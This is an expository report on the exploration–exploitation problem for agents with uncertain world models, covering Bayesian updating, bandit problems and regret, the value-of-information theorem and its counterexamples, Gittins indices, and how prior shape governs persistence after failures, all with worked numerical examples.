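# Exploration and exploitation for agents with uncertain world models: acting on expected utility versus testing hypotheses

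## The choice between acting on a belief and testing it

The exploration–exploitation problem is how an agent should divide its choices between actions that look best on present evidence (exploitation) and actions whose outcomes would improve that evidence (exploration). A doctor faces it when choosing between an established drug and an untried one. A firm that has always charged high prices faces it too. Dai, Chen and Qian point out in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) that such a firm observes demand only at high prices. In both cases the agent's evidence comes from its own choices, so a mistaken belief about an action can persist because nobody takes that action.

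Decision theory's general rule for choice under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. Researchers have long disagreed about whether following this rule leads to enough exploration, or whether an agent needs a separate instruction to test its beliefs. Part of the disagreement is substantive, but a good part arises because people use the phrase "maximising expected utility" for two quite different agents.

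### Hypotheses, evidence and expected utility

A hypothesis, or world model, is a complete account of how likely each outcome is after each action. Write P(o | a, h) for the probability of outcome o after action a if hypothesis h is true. The agent does not know which hypothesis is true, so it gives each one a probability P(h). These probabilities are its prior before some piece of evidence arrives and its posterior afterwards. Bayes' rule leads from prior to posterior:

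P(h | a, o) = P(h) × P(o | a, h) ÷ [the sum of P(h′) × P(o | a, h′) over all hypotheses h′]

The agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave the observed outcome, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Philosophers call this conditionalization. A hypothesis becomes more probable if it gave the outcome a higher probability than the agent's hypotheses did on average, and less probable if it gave a lower one. If all the hypotheses gave the outcome the same probability, the posterior equals the prior and the agent has learned nothing about which is true.

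Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are:

EU(a) = the sum over all h and o of P(h) × P(o | a, h) × U(o)

Uncertainty about hypotheses and randomness in outcomes under each hypothesis enter the expected utility calculation in the same way. If an agent has only one choice to make, it does not matter whether an action has a 34% chance of success because the world is random or because the agent is unsure which world it is in. The difference matters only if the agent has later choices, because it can reduce its uncertainty about hypotheses but not the randomness.

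### One familiar action and one new one

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The agent knows that the familiar action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise gives nothing. The new action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 if hypothesis G (good) is true and with probability 0.1 if hypothesis B (bad) is true. The prior for G is 0.3. Utility equals the reward.

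| | Prior probability | Familiar action pays 1 | New action pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis G | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Hypothesis B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Expected reward now | | 0.5 | 0.34 |

The bottom right figure is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The familiar action has an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that considers only the present round takes it. The probability of reward from that action is 0.5 under both hypotheses, so by Bayes' rule the outcome leaves the probability of G at 0.3, and the agent makes the same choice in the next round. After a thousand rounds its belief is still 0.3 and it has never tried the new action. If G is true, it has given up 0.4 in expected reward each round.

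A single success with the new action would have changed the agent's choice. The new action has a higher expected reward than the familiar one once the probability of G passes 0.5. One success would raise that probability from 0.3 to 0.27 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.79, and the expected reward of the new action to about 0.74. One failure would lower the probability of G to about 0.05. The agent sees neither result because it never tries the new action.

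Clinical trials often have this structure. In *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, Berry (1976) compares a standard treatment whose success rate is known from long use with an experimental treatment whose success rate doctors can describe only with a probability distribution. In Berry's analysis, it can be right to give the current patient the experimental treatment even though its expected success rate is lower, because the result can help doctors choose better treatments for later patients.

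### Bandit problems, regret and discounting

The example is a bandit problem, named after an imagined slot machine with several arms. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards, although one of the averages may be known, as it is here. The agent sees only the reward of the action it chose, and no choice changes the options. This last condition is strong because it excludes cases such as a drug that permanently damages the patient or a price that drives customers away for good.

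Regret measures how well an agent does in such a problem. It is the expected reward lost, compared with always taking the best action. If m is the average reward of the best action, then over n rounds

regret = n × m − the expected total reward the agent collects

The statistician Herbert Robbins used a version of this measure in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (1952). He imagined a player who may toss either of two coins of unknown bias and receives a dollar for each head. A player who picks one coin at random and sticks to it can lose as much as 50 cents per toss, on average, by not knowing which coin is better. If the player instead keeps the same coin after a head and switches after a tail, the worst long-run loss falls to about 17 cents per toss. Robbins then showed that the loss per toss goes to zero over time, whatever the coins' biases, if the player mostly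 uses the coin with the better record but returns to each coin at preset, increasingly rare times.

In the two-action example, an agent that always takes the familiar action has no regret if B is true and a regret of 0.4 in every round if G is true. G has a prior probability of 0.3, so the expected regret is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 per round. By its own beliefs, then, the agent loses reward on average because it doesn't know which hypothesis is true, even though each of its choices is the best one for that round.

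Rewards in later rounds may count for less than rewards now. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward once for each round of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. The weights of all rounds from the current one onward add up to 1 ÷ (1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, call this sum the agent's horizon, which is roughly the number of rounds the agent cares about. Discounting can represent the chance of stopping rather than impatience, since Berry notes that a similar calculation describes a trial that has a constant probability, 1 − γ, of ending with each patient.

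### The greedy agent and the far-sighted agent

A greedy agent always takes the action whose next outcome has the highest expected utility, and gives no weight to what it would learn. Berry calls this procedure "myopic" because it treats each patient as though there were no others. A far-sighted agent also maximises expected utility, but over its whole future, counting the better choices that learning will allow.

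The method for working out what a far-sighted agent should do is dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the early 1950s. Its core is a principle that Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, states for any process with several stages: whatever the first decision is, the decisions after it must be the best ones for the situation it leads to. For an agent that learns, the situation includes what the agent believes. In the example a single number p, the current probability of G, sums up that belief. Let V(p) be the most that the agent can expect to collect from here on, with discounting. Then V(p) is the larger of two quantities:

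familiar action: 0.5 + γ × V(p)

new action: (0.1 + 0.8p) + γ × the expected value of V(p′)

Here p′ is the probability of G after the agent has seen the result of the new action. The familiar action leaves the probability at p because it provides no new information, while the new action raises or lowers it. A greedy agent compares only 0.5 with 0.1 + 0.8p, so it behaves as a far-sighted agent would if γ were zero. At the starting belief of 0.3, trying the new action once lowers that round's expected reward by 0.5 − 0.34 = 0.16. The agent may discover that it can earn 0.4 more in every later round, and whether that possibility justifies the trial depends on γ.

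The two lines also explain why a far-sighted agent in a problem of this form does all its testing at the start and never returns to the new action after switching to the familiar one. If it is ever right to choose the familiar action, it stays right, because choosing it leaves the agent's belief unchanged and the next comparison is identical. *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits* (Berry and Fristedt, 1979) proves this for a broad class of ways of weighting the future, including a constant discount factor.

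Greedy choice is sometimes optimal. Berry describes a case that Feldman solved in 1962, in which doctors know that one treatment succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, but not which is which. Every result gives information about both treatments, and the greedy procedure is optimal. Over 100 patients, starting from even odds on which treatment is better, it achieves an expected success rate of 74%, compared with 75% for a doctor who knew the better treatment from the start. The greedy agent fails in the two-action example because its preferred action gives no information about the alternative.

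Writers on machine learning do not always distinguish the two agents. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, report that an agent trained on a "strictly greedy objective" still explores. They use "greedy" to mean that the training rewards only success in the task, with no bonus for novelty. Their main agent, a language model retrained to choose among three slot machines, had a discount factor of 0.9 between episodes and faced the same machines for 30 episodes on average. Its objective was therefore far-sighted in the sense used here, and exploring helped, as one would expect. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, the agent scored 0.70 and a standard exploration rule scored 0.61. When the machines changed after one episode on average, what the agent learned was seldom useful later, and its score fell to about that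 of random play.

In one test, Rentschler and Roberts made the objective strictly greedy by setting the discount factor between episodes to zero. The agent kept trying different machines and did about as well as before. They attribute this to choices that varied with the long, irregular history fed to the network, much as if the agent were choosing at random. If they are right, the exploration came from noise in the choices rather than from any weight on learning. In a maze-like task with several steps per episode, the same change cut the score from 0.67 to 0.41.

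*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) likewise describes exploration as a product of "greedy reward maximization", but it starts from the premise that an agent with no chance to try again has no reason to explore. That premise is sound, and it concerns far-sighted choice, since a test is worth running because it can improve a later decision. Dai and his co-authors rightly distinguish the full dynamic programme, which weighs an action's informational value against its immediate reward, from a myopic policy, which may settle on a poor action too early. They add that the full programme is usually too hard to compute, which is one reason practical systems use simpler rules.

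### How the problem took shape

The biostatistician William Thompson first stated the problem in 1933, arguing that even meagre data should guide the treatment of the next patients. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019) describes the later history. Allied analysts struggled with the problem so much during the Second World War that, according to Peter Whittle, someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. Robbins, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, posed it again in 1952 as a simplified form of the general question of how we learn from experience. The term "two-armed bandit" appeared in a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin. That same year, Bellman applied dynamic programming to a version with one known arm, one unknown arm and a constant discount factor, as in the example above. Gittins and Jones discovered in 1974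 that, with discounting and an endless horizon, the far-sighted agent can compute a separate index for each arm and choose the arm with the highest. *Herbert Robbins* (Lai and Siegmund, 2018) follows Robbins's own line of work to a 1985 paper by Lai and Robbins and to the "upper confidence bound" rules, whose regret grows only as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

### Three questions inside one

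"Does maximising expected utility explore enough?" runs together questions that can have different answers.

A far-sighted agent that maximizes expected utility sometimes chooses a test, meaning an action that looks worse in the short term. Berry's experimental treatment is an example, and a theorem on the value of information gives the general reason. A greedy agent, by definition, never takes such an action.

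Whether maximising expected utility leads an agent to test enough to find the truth depends partly on the agent's patience and its prior, and the instruction to maximise expected utility specifies neither. A far-sighted agent stops testing when it expects another test to lose more than it gains, and it may still be wrong at that point. Fudenberg and He cite Rothschild's 1974 result that, at a fixed discount factor, even an optimal policy can settle on the worse arm with positive probability. They prove that as the discount factor approaches 1, the average regret per round of an optimal policy shrinks towards zero whatever the true parameters are, provided that the prior spreads its probability widely and evenly enough. They also construct a prior that fails this condition, for which every optimal policy stays with an inferior arm forever.

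Jacko observes that researchers disagree about whether finding the truth is the right standard. Those who follow Lai and Robbins put identifying the better arm with certainty ahead of the rewards collected along the way. Followers of Berry and of Gittins trade learning against reward, and the length of the trial or the discount factor sets the balance. If B is true in the two-action example, each trial of the new action lowers expected reward by 0.4, and what the agent learns only confirms the choice it would have made anyway. An observer may care more about later rounds than the agent does, so Fudenberg and He use one discount factor for the agent's choices and another for judging the results. A policy can then be optimal for an impatient agent but look poor to a more patient observer.

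## When testing a hypothesis maximises expected utility

A far-sighted agent runs a test when it expects to gain more utility from better later choices than it loses by testing. The simplest case is a test with no such loss. In *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967), I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by looking at the result of such a test before it chooses, and that it expects to do better if the result might change its choice.

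Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A person betting on a horse can estimate its chances just from the fact that a champion jockey will ride it, or from everything known about the race. Ayer pointed out that, on one theory of probability, both estimates are correct relative to their evidence, so the theory gives no reason to prefer the second. Good replied that people who use more evidence can expect to choose better.

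Others had reached the result before him. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, shows that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. She showed that a person who faces a series of bets knowing more about each event has total expected gains at least as large as those of a person who faces the same bets knowing less. Frank Ramsey, whose work on probability Hosiasson had read in manuscript, proved a similar result in a two-page note he never published. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, thinks the real advance was that these writers all defined the value of a set of beliefs as the utility of the action it leads the agent to choose.

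### The proof

Write U(a, h) for the expected utility of action a if hypothesis h is true. An agent that chooses now picks one action and expects

choosing now = the maximum over a of [the sum over h of P(h) × U(a, h)]

Suppose that the agent can first see a piece of evidence e, which may turn out in several ways. After each result it will pick the action that is best by its new beliefs, so beforehand it expects

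looking first = the sum over e of P(e) × the maximum over a of [the sum over h of P(h | e) × U(a, h)]

Bayes' rule says that P(e) × P(h | e) equals P(h) × P(e | h). The probabilities P(e | h) also add up to 1 over the possible results. Both quantities can therefore use the same terms:

looking first = the sum over e of the maximum over a of [the sum over h of P(h) × P(e | h) × U(a, h)]

choosing now = the maximum over a of the sum over e of [the sum over h of P(h) × P(e | h) × U(a, h)]

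An agent that looks before acting can pick a different action for each result, instead of one action for all of them. This cannot lower its expected utility, because it is free to pick the same action every time. Its expected utility rises unless a single action is best after every result. In *Don’t Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that can set the best tax regime for each state instead of one regime for the whole country.

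In the two-action example, suppose that the agent has one choice left and can first watch somebody else try the new action once. Without watching, it takes the familiar action, with an expected utility of 0.5. If it watches, it sees a success with probability 0.34 and switches to the new action, which then has an expected utility of about 0.735. If it sees a failure, it stays with the familiar action. Its expected utility with watching is therefore 0.34 × 0.735 + 0.66 × 0.5 = 0.58, which is 0.08 higher than without.

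Ramsey's proof shows the same fact on a graph of the best available expected reward against p, the probability of hypothesis G. The line is flat at 0.5 until p reaches 0.5, where it bends upwards. Evidence moves the current belief from 0.3 to either 0.79 or 0.05, which average to 0.3 when weighted by their probabilities. Because the line never bends downwards, its average height at the two new points, with the same weights, is at least its height at 0.3. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, uses this picture to show that the theorem doesn't require conditionalization. The agent only needs to trust its future beliefs, meaning that if it learned it would later give a claim a probability of 70%, it would give the claim 70% now.

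### What the theorem assumes

Evidence is "free" only if obtaining it uses up no money, time or opportunities and leaves the outcomes as valuable as before. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz 2021) describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and could first find out who the villain is, but reasonably prefers not to know. A test can also destroy what it examines. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks that it is dry by lighting it.

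Looking must also give the agent no relevant information beyond the evidence itself. In another of Schwarz's cases, a reliable predictor has put $1 in a black box if she predicted that the agent would look out of the window, or $2 in a white box if she predicted that it wouldn't. The agent thinks the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average, against $0.50 for the black box. If it does look, it will conclude that the predictor expected it to, and it will take the black box. By its present probabilities that choice is worth only $0.50, so it prefers not to look, even though the weather it would see is irrelevant to the boxes.

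Schwarz's case assumes causal decision theory, in which an agent judges actions by what they would bring about. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, in which an agent judges actions by what they indicate. In both cases, the theorem fails because a predictor has anticipated the agent's decision. An ordinary bandit problem has no such predictor, and its reward probabilities don't depend on what the agent decides to observe.

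A less exotic difficulty is that the agent must be certain that it will conditionalize. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, imagines Ann, who can bet on the second toss of a coin of unknown bias. A small bet wins or loses $1, and a large one wins $2 or loses $10. With no evidence about the coin, Ann expects nothing from the small bet and may as well not bet. Seeing the first toss would raise the probability that the second lands the same way to 2/3, and a small bet on that side would then be worth a third of a dollar. But Ann fears that she might overreact and take the large bet, which is worth −$2 if the true figure is 2/3. If she gives overreacting a probability of ε, seeing the toss is worth

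(1 − ε) ÷ 3 − 2ε

This is negative once ε exceeds 1/7, so Ann should then refuse the free evidence, even if she would have conditionalized correctly. (In Neth's version, Ann's overreaction takes her to a probability of 0.9, where the two bets tie, so the example needs a slightly stronger overreaction.) Neth gives a similar explanation for why some investors avoid checking their shares every day. The theorem still holds for an agent that is uncertain about the world but not about its own reasoning, though people and machines that might malfunction are seldom in that position.

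Ahmed and Salow question whether observations are always exact. Their example is a clock with 60 possible hand positions and no markings. An agent that takes a quick look can tell the hand's position only to within one on either side. For 60 cents, the agent can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the position is odd, or one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, an agent that looks can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so the agent buys the ticket on even numbers and loses. The same happens at every position, so an agent that foresees this will refuse to look.

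Ahmed and Salow argue that an agent left with positions 52, 53 and 54 may be unable to infer that the hand is in the middle, because it may not know exactly which positions its evidence has left open. That view of perception is controversial, and they claim only that nobody can rule it out in advance. When the evidence is a plain success or failure, the agent knows which one it saw, so Good's proof applies.

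The remaining assumption concerns attitudes to risk. Lara Buchak has defended a theory in which a rational agent may give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) uses a version that starts from the worst outcome and weights each improvement on it by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. An agent might be offered either $1,000 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing with probability 1%, $1,000 with probability 89% and $2,000 with probability 10%. The gamble scores 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.1² × 1,000 ≈ 990, so the agent prefers the certain $1,000.

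Suppose the agent can learn for free whether its ticket is one of the 11 in every 100 on which the two options differ. If it is, the gamble offers $2,000 with probability 10/11, which scores about 1,653, and the agent will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Looking first therefore amounts to taking the gamble, which the agent currently ranks lower, so it declines to look. Campbell-Moore and Salow cite a 1988 result by Wakker that every theory permitting this kind of risk-avoidance leads agents to refuse free evidence in some cases. They leave open whether that counts against the theories or in favour of sometimes not looking. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have these preferences, so the objection bears on whether to maximise expected utility, not on how much testing a maximiser would do.

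### Why uncertainty alone is no reason to test

*Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a forum post about agents that are unsure what they should value, explains that an agent can be very unsure of its hypotheses and still have no reason to test them. If it expects no observation to change its beliefs, it acts on the weighted average of its hypotheses. The post proposes looking at expected information gain, which measures how far the agent expects its beliefs to move, rather than uncertainty.

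Good's theorem sets a stricter condition, because a belief can change a lot without changing what the agent does. If the familiar action in the example gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, a success with the new action would still raise the probability of G from 0.3 to 0.79. But the new action's expected reward would then be about 0.74, which is less than the familiar action's 0.8. The agent would take the familiar action whatever it saw, so a single free observation would have no value.

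Two free observations would together be worth about 0.02. Two successes in a row have a probability of 0.25 and would raise the new action's expected reward to about 0.88, so the value of the pair is 0.25 × (0.8776 − 0.8). If each observation slightly reduced the agent's reward, an agent that valued them one at a time would turn down the first and never get to the second. To decide correctly about one test, an agent may have to consider the tests that could follow it.

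### When the test has a price

In a bandit problem, an agent that runs a test gives up some expected reward in that round, which was 0.16 in the original example. Suppose three equally weighted rounds remain and the agent tries the new action in the first. The table compares its best plan after that with taking the familiar action in all three rounds.

| Round | What the agent does | Change in expected reward |
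|---|---|---|
| 1 | Takes the new action | −0.16 |
| 2 | Takes the new action again after a success, otherwise the familiar one | +0.08 |
| 3 | Takes the new action after two successes, otherwise the familiar one | +0.0944 |
| Total | | +0.0144 |

The gain in round two is the value of the free observation calculated above, 0.34 × (0.7353 − 0.5) = 0.08. In round three, the agent benefits only if it has seen two successes, which happens with probability 0.25. The new action's expected reward is then 0.8776, so the gain is 0.25 × (0.8776 − 0.5) = 0.0944. With two rounds left, the agent should not test, because it would give up 0.16 to gain 0.08. With three rounds left, the total gain is 0.1744, slightly more than the 0.16 it gives up, so it should test. A fourth round would add another 0.0944, raising the net gain to about 0.11.

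The small net gain over three rounds depends on the agent's freedom to change its mind twice. If it had to keep the new action for both remaining rounds after a first success, its expected gain would be 0.08 in each, which exactly cancels the expected loss of 0.16 from the test. The extra 0.0144 comes from being able to switch back when a success is followed by a failure. Those results have a combined probability of 0.09 and return the agent's belief to 0.3, where going back to the familiar action avoids an expected loss of 0.16. Planning for later corrections can therefore justify a test that would not be worthwhile if the agent could decide only once.

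### Beliefs as part of the state

The earlier equation for V(p) already counts the agent's belief as part of its situation. It extends to any set of hypotheses and to problems in which actions change the world. Let s be the state of the world that the agent can see, such as a robot's position or a patient's condition. Let b be the agent's belief, which is the list of probabilities it gives its hypotheses. The Bellman equation is then

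V(s, b) = the maximum over a of [R(s, b, a) + γ × the sum over o of P(o | s, b, a) × V(s′, b′)]

Its terms are as follows.

- V(s, b) is the most that the agent can expect to collect from this point on, after discounting.
- R(s, b, a) is the expected reward in this round from action a, averaged over the hypotheses according to b.
- γ is the discount factor.
- P(o | s, b, a) is the agent's own forecast of outcome o. It averages the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is.
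- V(s′, b′) is the value of the situation after that outcome. Here s′ is the new state of the world and b′ is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives.

In a bandit problem, s never changes, so it can be left out. With two hypotheses, b reduces to the single number p, and we recover the earlier equation.

The value of learning is all in V(s′, b′), so the equation has no separate term for curiosity. Ramsey's picture shows where this value comes from. The expected value of a complete plan fixed in advance is an average over the hypotheses, so it plots as a straight line against p. V is the value of the best plan at each belief, so its graph follows the highest of these lines and bends upwards. Its average over the possible posteriors can therefore never be less than its value at the prior. This is Good's theorem applied to a whole future of choices. An agent that solves the equation already gives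 each test its proper weight, and a separate bonus for learning would count the same benefit twice.

When a fixed number of rounds remains, the agent can solve the equation by working backwards from the last one, as in the three-round table. With discounting and an endless future, the first trial in the example is worthwhile if γ is above about 0.64. At that value, the weights of all the rounds add up to about 2.8, which is close to the three rounds needed without discounting.

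### The Gittins index

Solving the equation directly becomes very laborious with several uncertain actions, since the agent has to consider every combination of beliefs about them. Gittins and Jones solved the discounted version of this bandit problem in 1974 by always taking the action with the highest index, and Gittins set out the general method in 1979. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) repeats a story told by the mathematician Peter Whittle, in which a scholar says the bandit problem isn't the kind of problem that can be solved.

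An action's Gittins index depends only on what the agent believes about that action. Suppose the agent can keep trying an uncertain action or, at any point, retire permanently on a guaranteed reward of λ per round. It should retire at once if λ is very high and try the action if λ is very low. The index is the value of λ at which these two choices are equally good.

Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, describes a simple way to compute the index. Let m(b) be the action's expected reward under belief b, and let W(b) be the most that the agent can gain by trying the action instead of retiring at once. Then

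W(b) = the larger of 0 and [m(b) − λ + γ × the expected value of W(b′)]

The index is the lowest λ at which W(b) is zero. A computer can approximate it by guessing a value of λ, solving the equation over a large but finite number of future rounds, and then raising the guess if W(b) is positive or lowering it if W(b) is zero.

The table gives the index for two actions. One is an untried action whose success probability has a uniform prior, so the agent treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The other is the new action in the running example, at the starting belief of 0.3.

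| Discount factor | Untried action, uniform prior | New action in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

For the uniform prior, *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) gives the value at a discount factor of 0.8, and Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015) give the value at 0.99 in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*. The recursion above gives the other values. With a discount factor of zero, the index is the expected reward. The index rises with the discount factor because the agent has more rounds to use a good discovery. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would rather try an action it knows nothing about than accept a sure 0.86 per round.

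When one action is familiar and the other uncertain, *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) states that the optimal rule is to try the uncertain action if its index is above the sure payoff and avoid it if the index is below. The new action's index is above 0.5 at all three positive discount factors in the table, so a far-sighted agent would try it in each case.

The index also determines when to stop. Suppose the agent with the uniform prior tries its action and fails each time, while a familiar action offers 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.8, the index falls to 0.44 after one failure, so the agent switches to the familiar action. At 0.99, the index is 0.70 after one failure, 0.57 after two and 0.47 after three, according to Villar and colleagues' table, so the more patient agent tries three times before switching. Greater uncertainty can also raise the index. *Some results on the Gittins index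 for a normal reward process* shows that when rewards follow a normal distribution, the index never falls as the prior becomes more spread out.

A problem the economist Martin Weitzman posed in 1979 shows why the index differs from the expected gain of a single test. Scully and Terenin give a version with three boxes. An agent may keep the contents of only one box and has already opened one that holds 10. Opening either of the others costs 1. Box A holds 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box B holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing.

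The agent should open B first, even though A would be the better choice if it could open only one more box. Opening only A raises its expected total from 10 to 11, while opening only B raises it to 10.6. When the agent can open both, starting with B and opening A only if B is empty gives 11.4 on average, while the opposite order gives 11.3. Ranking the boxes by index also puts B first, because an agent should be indifferent between opening A and keeping a sure 12, and between opening B and keeping a sure 13. B's prize is less likely but larger, and the agent can still open A if B is empty.

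### When the index fails

The index rule is optimal because each action's prospects do not change while the agent does something else. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, explain that no decision is then irrevocable, because an action the agent postpones offers the same opportunity later. The rule can fail if an action's prospects change while the agent ignores it, or if the result of one action carries information about another.

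Adding a third action to the running example shows the problem with shared information. Suppose this action always gives a reward of 0.3 and reveals whether G or B is true. Its index is 0.3 because its reward never varies, so an agent following the index rule never takes it. At a discount factor of 0.9, taking it once gives 0.2 less reward than the familiar action. Knowing the truth then raises the expected reward by 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 in every later round, which is worth 1.08 after discounting, for a net gain of 0.88. An agent following the index rule would start with the new action, for a net gain of about 0.75. It misses the better plan because the index judges each action alone, and the third action is worth taking only for what it reveals about the new one.

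Many real tests are of this kind. A laboratory assay has no benefit in itself but helps a doctor choose among treatments, and one physics experiment may bear on many theories. The hypotheses in this report are complete world models, so a single observation will often change the agent's forecasts for several actions. The index is therefore of limited use to the agent, but the Bellman equation still applies.

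The proofs that the index rule is optimal also assume a constant discount factor and an infinite horizon. With a fixed number of equally weighted rounds, the rule is no longer exactly optimal. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives a counterexample with normal rewards, in which the index rule starts with the second action once that action's expected reward passes about 0.082, while the optimal plan does so only from about 0.116. The practical loss appears to be small. Lattimore reports that the two strategies behave almost identically with two actions and short horizons, and Scully and Terenin also describe several problems that the theorem doesn't cover in which index-based rules perform very well.

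Even where the index rule is optimal, Rothschild's result still applies, and the agent may settle on a worse action for ever.

### Why exact planning is usually out of reach

Without the index, the amount of calculation grows very quickly as options are added. Villar and colleagues count the steps needed to solve the Bellman equation for a clinical trial in which each treatment either succeeds or fails, so the belief about a treatment depends only on its numbers of successes and failures. Even in this simple case, their formula gives about 1.1 billion evaluations for three treatments and a planning horizon of 100 patients, and about 4 × 10²⁰ for ten treatments. With the index, the count is 4,851 for any number of treatments, because the agent can analyse each one separately and reuse the same table.

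In general world models, counts of successes and failures are not enough to summarise the agent's history, because the order of events may matter, actions may change the state, and one observation may bear on every hypothesis. An exact planner may then have to treat every possible history as a separate case. With only two actions and two outcomes per action, there are four possible continuations each round and about a trillion histories after 20 rounds. The planner must also compute a posterior for each history, which is hard when there are very many hypotheses.

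Approximate planning can work well when the index is available. Chakravorty and Mahajan cite a result by Katehakis and Veinott that small errors in the indices cause only small losses in performance. When the index is not available, a common approach is to plan only a few rounds ahead, but this can leave out the later gains that justify a test. In the running example, an agent that plans only two rounds ahead calculates in every round that a test would lose 0.16 and gain 0.08, so it never tries the new action, even with a thousand rounds left. Thompson sampling is another substitute for full planning that takes little computation. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts as if it were true.

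## What repeated failures do to an agent's beliefs

When an agent tests a new action and it fails repeatedly, each failure lowers the probability of the hypotheses that made the action look good. The agent switches once another action has a higher expected utility, so it needs no separate rule for when to give up.

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds of G are the probability of G divided by the probability of B, and Bayes' rule then takes a short form:

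new odds = old odds × P(outcome | G) ÷ P(outcome | B)

When the agent takes the new action, a failure has probability 0.1 if G is true and 0.9 if B is true. Each failure therefore divides the odds of G by 9, and each success multiplies them by 9.

Suppose the agent begins with a probability of 90% for G instead of 30%, or odds of 9 to 1. One failure makes the odds even. The new action's expected reward is then 0.5, the same as the familiar action's, so a greedy agent is indifferent. A second failure lowers the odds to 1 to 9 and the expected reward to 0.18, and the greedy agent switches. Far-sighted agents don't persist much longer in this case. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 also stops after two failures in a row, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 stops after three.

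The agent never rejects G outright, although it would under a rule that discards a whole model after surprising data. G still has a probability of 10% when the greedy agent switches. If the agent then saw somebody else succeed with the new action, the odds would be even again.

### How the shape of the prior sets the agent's patience

Another agent could start out just as hopeful but give up much more slowly. Suppose it treats every success rate θ between 0 and 1 as possible, not just 0.9 and 0.1. A convenient prior for this is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a ÷ (a + b) and density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). After s successes and f failures, Bayes' rule turns it into Beta(a + s, b + f), so a and b work like counts of successes and failures the agent has already seen.

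Beta(9, 1) has a mean of 0.9. After n failures the mean is 9 ÷ (10 + n), which reaches 0.5 after eight failures and falls below it after nine. For the agent with two hypotheses, the expected success rate fell below 0.5 after two failures. Its 90% probability for G gave it a slightly lower starting rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, but that explains little of the difference, because Beta(8.2, 1.8) also has a mean of 0.82 and takes seven failures to fall below 0.5.

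| Prior | Expected success rate | Failures in a row until it is below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for G, 10% for B | 0.82 | 2 |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 1 |
| Beta(9, 1) | 0.9 | 9 |
| Beta(90, 10) | 0.9 | 81 |

If an agent considers only two possible success rates, a failure is nine times as likely under one as under the other, and the agent can't move to a rate in between. Under Beta(9, 1), a failure counts against a rate of 0.9 but only weakly against 0.8 or 0.7, so the agent's estimate falls gradually. An agent with a Beta(90, 10) prior has the equivalent of 100 trials behind it. Beta(0.9, 0.1) puts most of its weight on rates so close to 1 that a single failure nearly rules them out. An observer who knows only that an agent expects to succeed 90% of the time therefore can't predict whether it will quit after one failure or after eighty-one.

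### How long to keep trying for a prize

Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which Pierre-Simon Laplace used in the eighteenth century to derive his rule of succession. Zabell (1989) gives the rule in its general form, in which an agent that has seen r successes in m independent trials should expect the next trial to succeed with probability (r + 1) ÷ (m + 2).

For a run of n failures the derivation is short. If the success rate is θ, the run has probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The probability of n failures, averaged over all values of θ, is

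the integral of (1 − θ)ⁿ from 0 to 1 = 1 ÷ (n + 1)

By the same formula, the probability of n + 1 failures is 1 ÷ (n + 2). The probability of n failures followed by a success is the difference between the two:

1 ÷ (n + 1) − 1 ÷ (n + 2) = 1 ÷ [(n + 1)(n + 2)]

Dividing this by the probability of n failures gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds, which is 1 ÷ (n + 2). It is 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one failure and 1/10 after eight.

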